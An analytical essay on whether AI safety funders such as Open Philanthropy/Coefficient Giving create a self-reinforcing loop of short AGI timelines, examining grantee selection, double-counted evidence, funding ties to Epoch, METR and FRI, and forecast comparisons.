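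A funder's choice of grantees can produce agreement with its forecast even if no grantee defers to it. Suppose half of a funder's applicants expect AGI in five years and half in 20, and the funder approves those with the shorter timeline three times as often. Three-quarters of its grantees will then expect AGI in five years. The funder may have chosen well, since a project that needs 15 years is of little use if AGI is five years away. It makes a mistake only if it later treats its grantees' agreement as evidence that its forecast was right.

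A commenter on an earlier post by Clarke drew a comparison with philosophy, where about 70 percent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, against 16 percent of all philosophers in the same survey. This is probably partly because believers are more likely to enter philosophy of religion. Karnofsky recognised a similar problem in 2016. A reply to the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes him as writing that the technical advisers he had talked to most were close friends, including Dario Amodei, and not a representative sample of researchers.

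Someone whose job exists because a problem is urgent has little reason to look for evidence that it can wait. Even if they are honest, they may check evidence against their timeline more carefully than evidence for it. Applicants who know what a funder believes also have a reason to write proposals that fit those beliefs.

In the last step, the funder mistakes its own forecast for outside evidence. This can happen simply because people leave out where their numbers came from. Clarke (2022) suspected, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when nearly all of them came from the same ten or so thinkers. Evan Gaensbauer described a case in the comments. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain ability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed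 it, and those people had heard it from others, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right, but the repetition had not made the claim any more likely to be true, because Gaensbauer had heard roughly one expert's opinion a dozen times.

### Counting one measurement three times

Suppose a funder gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. Three grantees each report evidence that doubles the odds. If the reports are independent, the funder should double the odds three times, to 8 to 4, or 67 percent. If all three rest on the same measurement, the funder should double them only once, to 2 to 4, or 33 percent.

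The table converts these probabilities into constant yearly hazards. If returns are logarithmic and there is no other reason to discount the future, the spending rate under the basic rule is equal to the hazard.

| What the three reports share | AGI within five years | Yearly hazard and spending rate | First-year grants from $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 20% | 4.5% | $0.9 billion |
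| All of their evidence | 33% | 8.1% | $1.6 billion |
| Half of it | 50% | 13.9% | $2.8 billion |
| None of it | 67% | 22.0% | $4.4 billion |

A funder that counts one measurement as three therefore spends nearly three times too fast. In the half-shared case, the shared evidence multiplies the odds by √2, and so does each of the three grantees' own evidence, so the total is (√2)⁴, or 4.

The funder can make this mistake even if every grantee has analysed the measurement carefully and reported it accurately. To correct it, the funder has to ask what each grantee's confidence is based on, rather than how confident each grantee is.

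### When the loop fades and when it grows

In the example, the funder makes the mistake once. In a loop, its new forecast also moves the grantees' forecasts, which then move the funder's again. Let g be the size of each move by the funder as a fraction of the one before, measured in doublings of the odds. If genuine evidence doubles the odds at the start, the total number of doublings is

**1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is below 1**

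| g | Total effect on the odds | AGI within five years, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | 33% |
| 0.25 | × 2.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | × 4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | × 32 | 89% |
| 1 or more | No limit | Approaches 100% |

When g is below 1, each round adds less than the last and the loop fades, but the forecast still ends up too high. The error can be large if g is close to 1.

The value of g depends on how many grantees the funder listens to. If three grantees each copy the funder's latest forecast change in full, and the funder then moves its forecast by a fifth of the change each one reports, g is 0.6. With five such grantees, g is 1, so each change causes another of the same size and the forecast keeps moving without new evidence. A growing funder should therefore give each grantee's timeline less weight as it adds grantees, unless the new ones bring evidence of their own.

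The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the first piece of evidence halves the odds, the forecast should fall to 11 percent, but a loop with g at 0.5 lowers it to 6 percent. A funder with long timelines could also keep them by choosing grantees who share them and never funding work that would prove the forecast wrong. The loop exaggerates the effect of the first evidence in either direction, so its existence would not by itself show that AGI is further away than funders think.

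### Taylor's charge and the replies

In a 2019 essay, the researcher Jessica Taylor argued that social pressures shifted AGI forecasts towards early dates. She began with an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, for fear that publishing them would speed up AGI. A colleague of hers remarked that nobody could disprove such a claim.

The main mechanism Taylor described was that a project is easier to fund if its leader promises results soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, which won 1.3 billion euros from the European Union after its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. She also cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt in the 1980s to build intelligent computers. The New York Times reported in 1992 that some American computer scientists thought their colleagues may have exaggerated the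 Japanese threat to win more government money. Taylor added that AI researchers had treated critics badly, which left fewer people willing to challenge early dates. She called the result a scam but wrote that most of it was self-deception, not conscious lying.

One commenter objected to using words like "scam" for honest people with unconscious biases. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but pointed out that most people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Another reader answered that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because people then need their advice.

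Others denied that AI researchers were biased towards early dates, arguing that many researchers feared a repeat of the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and regarded long timelines as the respectable view. Commenters discussing secrecy compared AGI to early work on nuclear weapons, where discussing the physics openly could have helped the wrong people. One suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say how much these depend on arguments they will not share.

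Taylor gave good reasons to think that early AGI forecasts attract money, but much less evidence that funders treat their grantees' forecasts as independent confirmation. Events since 2019 have also favoured the people she doubted. Six years later, one commenter admitted to having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical impact and wrote that its promoters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. Those incentives might still have been as bad as Taylor thought, so evidence about incentives can't settle whether a forecast is right.

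Ben Hoffman made a related charge about evaluation in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He compared the movement to a three-year-old who covers her own behaviour chart with stickers and expects her parents to be proud. He also complained that Open Philanthropy's main donor relied largely on Open Philanthropy's own opinion of how effective it was. A reader replied that this made the donor, Good Ventures, sound like a trusting outsider, when it had helped create Open Philanthropy and shared an office with it. That close relationship means Open Philanthropy wasn't misleading a distant donor, but it doesn't provide an outside check on Open Philanthropy's effectiveness.

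### The opposite charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) accuses Open Philanthropy of sustaining timelines that were too long. He writes that before ChatGPT, a median timeline of about 30 years and a low estimate of the danger controlled its AI funding. He recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's timelines and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 5 percent chance of catastrophe were representative. His own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should therefore expect Open Philanthropy to judge its applications by those estimates.

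He does not think anyone was dishonest. He describes the staff as "very earnest people trying to figure out what was legit" who underestimated how hard it is to keep funders and friends from influencing their beliefs.

Several people disputed the facts. In 2017, Toby Ord had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, himself included, to draw their AGI forecasts without seeing one another's curves. The medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. William MacAskill recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. On LessWrong, one commenter replied that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios.

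Another reply on LessWrong described a confidential talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly, in case this encouraged others to build AI without persuading them it was dangerous. If this account is right, the published forecasts were a poor guide to what some insiders believed. Grantees who relied on those forecasts would have passed long timelines back to a funder whose advisers had shorter ones.

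Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the reports were a good-faith attempt to open the reasoning to criticism. He agreed that it was a complication that the authors worked for a large funder, but he considered this minor compared with the benefit of having the discussion at all. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition of transformative AI was very demanding, and that his own median estimate for its arrival was still about 2045.

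Yudkowsky also argued that Open Philanthropy's prize contest for challenges to its views had predictably rewarded essays in favour of longer timelines and lower risk. He suggested that professional forecasters might have picked up the same preference. A LessWrong reply gave figures that count against this suggestion about forecasters. In 2020, Cotra projected a $1 billion training run in 2025. Two years later, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 $100 million. Their estimates should have been much higher if they had been echoing Open Philanthropy.

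### What the loop predicts

Shorter timelines alone do not reveal a loop, because real progress in AI would shorten them too. The two explanations differ in what else should happen:

| | If the loop is the main cause | If outside evidence is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Order of changes | The funder moves first and grantees follow | Everyone moves soon after the same events |
| People without the funder's money | Their forecasts barely change | Their forecasts change as well |
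| Sources | Many forecasts lead back to a few people or measurements the funder paid for | Separate measurements agree |
| Accuracy | Early dates pass without the predicted abilities | Short-term predictions hold up about as often as stated |
| Unwelcome results | Grantees rarely publish evidence for later dates | They publish it as readily as evidence for earlier ones |

Comparing grantees with outsiders does not settle whether the grantees' timelines are too short. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports surveys in which the median expert gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Grantees who expect AGI within a few years might have talked themselves into it, or they might know more about recent progress. The superforecasters were distant from the funder, yet their estimates of training costs were badly wrong.

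Paying for a measurement does not make the result circular either. Around the end of 2024, Cotra wrote that her timelines had shortened because AI agents were improving on difficult tests almost twice as fast as she had expected. Open Philanthropy had paid for a number of such tests, but the results could have gone either way. Cotra later said she had expected agents to need two to three years to master the tests, and slower progress would have been a reason to lengthen her timelines. If the loop were operating, a funder would be expected to accept the fast result and explain away the slow one.

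A grantee also makes the loop less likely when it says what would show that a short timeline was wrong. Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's larger grantees, did this for Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting the prediction as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several things the prediction implies, such as carrying out nearly all AI research and development.

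Funders can also weaken a loop without knowing whether they are in one. They can collect forecasts before the forecasters see one another's, as Ord did, and ask each person for a view that doesn't defer to other people's. In a note in *Broad timelines*, one forecaster describes doing roughly that to avoid "deference cascades", but admits that conversations with many other people had shaped even the independent view. Including deference made that person's median somewhat later but also raised the probability of very early dates, which a funder that asked only for the median would have missed.

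## Evidence for and against a self-reinforcing loop

In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Alexander Berger named the evidence that had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. Grant records show whether Coefficient Giving funds each organisation that produced this evidence, so the letter is a good place to look for a self-reinforcing loop.

### What changed the chief executive's mind

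Berger spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and US policy, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as solvable as his colleagues thought. He cites three kinds of measurement to explain why he changed his mind. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, showed no sign of slowing. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, seemed to be growing faster. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that new models were passing tests much sooner than most experts or superforecasters had predicted.

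He also mentions that Anthropic's coding tool helped build another of the company's products. In the same passage, he links to a social media post by Ajeya Cotra and an 80,000 Hours page on AGI timelines in 2025, apparently to support his remark that progress may have paused in mid-2025.

Berger gave some reasons for doubt. METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. He also joked that timelines seem to lengthen in summer and shorten in winter, and admitted that financial bubbles grow when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far.

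Most of this evidence concerns what AI systems have already done. A grantee can adopt its funder's AGI date without noticing, which can't happen with a test score. But the grantee still chooses which tests to run and which results to publicise, so its funder can still influence the evidence.

### Who pays for the measurements

| Source in the letter | Support from Coefficient Giving | Other ties |
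|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $21.8 million from 2022 to 2025, $26.1 million listed for 2026 | Built a software benchmark with METR |
| METR | None listed | $1.5 million in 2022 to its former parent organisation |
| FRI | At least $18.2 million | – |
| 80,000 Hours | General support in 2022 | – |
| Anthropic | None known | Moskovitz and Tuna invested early |

Of the organisations in the table, Epoch depends most on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, starting with $1.96 million in June 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch* confirms that first grant. Coefficient Giving provided about 96 percent of the money in the listed donations with stated amounts.

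In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a three-year, $68 million renewal of its support for Epoch, more than double what it gave in the previous four years. Epoch lists $22.7 million for October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of the renewal and so is probably the first year's payment. Epoch plans to triple its capacity and study the economics of AI.

Epoch AI also works for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and several governments, but it says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It seeks partners that give it full editorial independence over what it publishes. That protects individual reports, but an organisation that gets nearly all its donations from one funder still has a strong reason to keep that funder interested. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it will have more money if its work becomes more important. It therefore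 gains a little when investors become more optimistic about AI.

METR's funding looks quite different. METR names many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, and some money comes through pooled funds such as Longview's, where it isn't clear whose money reaches METR. METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) says this group of donors includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott.

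METR had an earlier financial link to Open Philanthropy through the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Open Philanthropy gave the center $265,000 in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records another $1.25 million that November. Two personal links are closer, as Cotra now works at METR and METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* lists Open Philanthropy's co-founder as a former unpaid adviser.

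FRI is a major grantee. Open Philanthropy paid for planning work by FRI's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, in 2021, and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* records $6.3 million over three years from December 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records another $10.1 million over three years from February 2025. Six smaller awards bring the total to at least $18.2 million. FRI has other donors, but the amounts they gave are not public.

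So Coefficient Giving has paid for at least two of Berger's three main measurements. Epoch and METR, which produced two of the three, also worked together on a benchmark in 2025, so their results may share some strengths and errors. But METR's measurement, probably the most influential of the three, depended little on Coefficient Giving's money.

### Former staff as outside experts

In 2020, Open Philanthropy's forecasts came from its own employees, and readers could see that. Today, a forecast by Cotra at METR or Tom Davidson at Forethought can reach Coefficient Giving as an outside group's opinion. The separation is incomplete, since Forethought tells donors in its *2025 Fundraiser* that Coefficient Giving has evaluated and endorsed it.

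Berger's link to Cotra's post is a small example. He knows her views well, so he probably didn't mistake her for an outside source, but a newer employee or a donor who reads the letter might.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close personal ties to the communities it funds. These ties give grantmakers useful information, but they also allow a funder and its grantees to exchange opinions without any report or grant record of it.

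### Tallinn and the AI Futures Project

Jaan Tallinn is the clearest documented case of a donor relying on forecasters he pays. He mostly defers to the *AI 2027* researchers on timelines, and their group, the AI Futures Project, says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a recommendation of $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project in its 2025 round, with Tallinn as the source. Of this, $500,000 is a matching pledge and $95,000 was an earlier advance. The remaining $1.44 million equals the grant that the group reported in September 2025, along with $3.05 million from private donors.

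The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, before it received this grant, and used the forecast's success to raise money. This order is consistent with the funder rewarding a short timeline, but also with it rewarding influential work.

The forecasters then moved their dates later during 2025, the year in which they raised this money. On their fundraising page, they also proposed giving the scenario a new ending with longer timelines, to show that they were not confident of AGI by 2027 or soon after. Both actions count against the first explanation, because the forecasters would have had good reason to avoid them if they had believed their income depended on an early date.

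Nor does the loop seem to have sped up Tallinn's giving, which is still well under 1 percent of his wealth a year.

Coefficient Giving has only a slight connection to the group. Open Philanthropy gave $550,000 to Sage, which Lifland co-founded, for forecasting software. If Coefficient Giving's staff have adopted the scenario's dates, those dates came mostly from research that other donors funded.

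### Evidence that grants did not produce

In September 2026, the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gave four reasons for shortening their timelines: rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software with little help, unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and their own daily use of AI. Grantees help measure progress in capabilities, but the other three reasons would exist without them.

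Revenue is the hardest of these for a loop to create, because customers who have never heard of Coefficient Giving are paying for AI products they find useful. But revenue measures demand, and a product can earn a great deal without being close to AGI. Daily use shows grantmakers directly what AI can do, but mostly on tasks like their own, such as writing and research.

Anyone with access to the same models can also check the capability measurements by giving the models similar tasks, and AI companies, governments and academics all have reasons to do so. A funded group could exaggerate progress for a while, but it would have trouble doing so for years if everyone else found that the models were failing.

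To see how much the funded evidence matters, take an invented example in which a grantmaker starts with a 20 percent chance of AGI within five years. Four signals each multiply the odds by 1.5: funded measurements, unfunded measurements, revenue and daily use. If the signals are independent, the chance rises to 56 percent, or to 46 percent without the funded measurements. Under the basic rule, with no other discounting, leaving out the funded measurements cuts the implied spending rate by about a quarter, from 16.4 to 12.2 percent a year. That is still far above the 4.5 percent implied by the initial 20 percent chance.

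The signals are not fully independent, because the revenue and the test results come from the same models. A grantmaker who treats good results on coding tests, fast-growing sales of coding tools and a good personal experience with a coding assistant as three separate discoveries is counting one measurement three times, even if no grantee was involved.

An error in how METR chose or timed its tasks would similarly affect every forecast that relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete. METR's *Why donate?* tells donors that this length doubled about every seven months for six years, and that the result is now "central to forecasts" of when AI will have transformative effects.

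The same appeal also advertises contrary evidence from METR's randomised trial, which found that experienced software developers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR would have had little reason to put this on its fundraising page if it wanted only to alarm donors.

METR also restricts who can donate to it. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has since banned donations from employees of the leading AI companies, so it can't benefit directly from Anthropic staff's new wealth. It still gets free access to models from the companies it assesses.

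### Paying for disagreement

Open Philanthropy's funding of FRI's panel of AI experts suggests that it did not just want its own view repeated. It gave $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. The panel's conditional median was 2050, 17 years later than the median of the AI safety leaders discussed below, and Coefficient Giving has not disowned that forecast.

Open Philanthropy gave FRI two grants before the $10.1 million grant of February 2025. One was $150,000 to bring together superforecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about existential risk and find out why. The other was $75,000 for FRI's report on a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the superforecasters had badly underestimated spending on AI training. So money followed FRI's slow forecasts as well as *AI 2027*'s fast one, although it came from different funders.

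The funder may still have used the two kinds of result differently. In his letter, Berger cites FRI's finding that its forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress, but not their long timelines. That is reasonable, because a comparison of past forecasts with events is better evidence than a forecast nobody can check yet. But a funder that remembers only FRI's evidence for short timelines could fund research supporting both views and learn only from the research that supports short ones.

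Two funders also offered prizes for arguments that might change their minds. The FTX Future Fund announced the first in September 2022 and published its own probabilities, including a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043. An essay that persuaded the Fund to move that figure below 10 percent or above 45 percent could win $500,000, and larger shifts could earn up to $1.5 million. The lower threshold required a smaller change in odds, so the rules made it slightly easier to win by arguing for a long timeline. FTX collapsed two months after the announcement, before the Fund had chosen any winners.

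Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, which offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays about AGI by 2043 or the risk of losing control of it. The judges looked for essays that informed their thinking, whether or not the essays changed a probability. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within about 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to become suddenly capable and uncontrollable.

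Both winners argued for less alarm, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint about the contest but counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy rewards only urgency. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have said publicly that any of them changed the organisation's forecast. The contest therefore shows that the organisation was willing to pay critics, but not that it acted on their arguments.

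### Forecasts from three groups

In February 2026, 59 people who planned to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered questions about timelines. The table compares their median with those of FRI's panel and of Metaculus in July 2026. The last column gives the spending rate under the basic rule, assuming logarithmic returns and a 1 percent discount rate for other risks.

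| Group | What counts as AGI | Median | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | Can do over 90% of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply than people | 2033 | 10.9% |
| Metaculus | Passes a set of tests, including a long conversation and assembling a model car | 2032 | 12.6% |
| FRI's experts | Beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | 3.9% |

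On a $12 billion fund, the summit's median implies spending $1.3 billion in the first year and FRI's about $470 million.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, though their differences don't all affect it in the same direction. The summit's definition includes physical work, which several respondents said had made their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. FRI's definition leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat a very good professional in every remaining occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years. The summit's definition allows for nearly 10 percent of jobs that AI can't do.

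FRI's figure also leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. The panel's median estimate was an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If its conditional dates are spread over that 80 percent, the unconditional median is about 2057, which lowers the spending rate to 3.2 percent. (This treats the panel's medians as if they came from one person, so it is only approximate.)

Selection probably explains more. People rarely become leaders in AI safety if they think AGI is a century away, and the summit's organisers invited only some of those leaders. The 59 also include only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking in the field, and complained that some had read memos by the field's most influential members before taking the survey. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading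 the memos.

The range of answers can also mislead readers about how uncertain each attendee is. Half of the attendees gave a median between 2031 and 2036, which shows only how much they agree with each other. An attendee with a median of 2033 might still think AGI has a substantial chance of arriving after 2050.

Forecasts on Metaculus, where anyone can take part, agree with those from the summit. This is some evidence that people reach short timelines without a grant from Coefficient Giving. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the site attracts people who already follow the AI safety debate. Metaculus also has funders in the field, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $750,000 for it in 2025.

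On a scale from minus two to plus two, the attendees gave misaligned AI takeover, the field's traditional concern, an average of minus 0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed more. However, attendees whose median forecast was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those with later medians leaned towards fewer. A self-reinforcing loop requires this link between short timelines and urgency, but people could hold both views without any influence from a funder.

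### Who moved first

| Date | Event | Median year, if given |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Metaculus forecast | 2043 |
| September 2020 | Cotra's report at Open Philanthropy | 2050 |
| June 2022 | First Open Philanthropy grant to Epoch | – |
| August 2022 | Cotra's revision | 2040 |
| 2022 | Metaculus forecast | 2039 |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* | – |
| September 2025 | AI Futures Project reports its new grant | – |
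| February 2026 | Summit survey | 2033 |
| March 2026 | Berger's letter | – |
| July 2026 | Metaculus forecast | 2032 |
| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving says its AI lead's timelines have shortened | – |
| October 2026 | First payment listed for Epoch after the renewal | – |

In 2020 the Metaculus median was already earlier than Cotra's, and by 2022 she had moved close to it. If the funder had led, its dates should have shortened before everyone else's. Metaculus forecasters and Cotra were predicting different events, so the years are not strictly comparable, but nothing suggests that the Metaculus forecasters were following her.

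Epoch could hardly have caused Cotra's revision either. She published it two months after Epoch's first grant from Open Philanthropy, and FRI's $6.3 million came four months later. She revised her forecast mainly because she had changed her mind about what a transformative model would need to do.

Berger followed others in the shift towards shorter timelines in 2025 and 2026. The people whose short timelines had proved more accurate than his must have made their predictions before he changed his mind. By then, the organisation had already set a goal of preparing for short timelines, and the summit's attendees had given their 2033 median the month before his letter. He may have influenced grantees afterwards.

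The result changes somewhat if Cotra counts as the funder. Her 2040 median came more than three years before Berger's letter, long enough for people who deferred to her to become grantees, publish their own views and help persuade him, but there is no record of this happening. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and several generations of better models followed before the letter. These releases would have shortened many people's timelines anyway.

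### Testing each link

The first step in the loop requires a short timeline that grantees can adopt. Coefficient Giving has not published a new AGI date to replace Cotra's, but grantees can still see which way its views have moved, because it has created a team for short timelines and announced that it is "urgently scaling" its work. Applicants can guess from this that a ten-year plan will be harder to get funded.

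It is unknown whether Coefficient Giving selects grantees with short timelines. Its other AI teams hedge across early and late dates, and it funds FRI, whose forecasts are long. But one well-known exception is weak evidence about more than 200 technical grants in a year. Finding out would require data on the timelines of successful and rejected applicants, which apparently nobody has collected.

There is stronger evidence that grantees use forecasts to ask for money, although most of it comes from outside Coefficient Giving's portfolio. METR and the AI Futures Project used research on the speed of AI progress to appeal for donations. Their appeals were public and mostly accurate, and any research group would advertise its best-known work.

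For the last step, Berger's letter shows that he learned from measurements paid for by Coefficient Giving, which he leads. He doesn't say how much weight he gave them, or whether he adjusted for having funded them, so outsiders can't tell whether he overcounted them. Tallinn openly defers to forecasters he funds, but this hasn't made him spend quickly. None of the documented cases includes all four steps.

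A funder could get much better data on whether a loop exists by asking its staff, grantees, rejected applicants and people with no connection to it for an AGI forecast every six months, using the same definition of AGI each time. The most useful comparison would be between grantees and applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant, because the two groups would be similar in almost everything except the money. If their timelines were similar when they applied and the grantees' later became shorter than the rejected applicants', the grants would be the likely cause.
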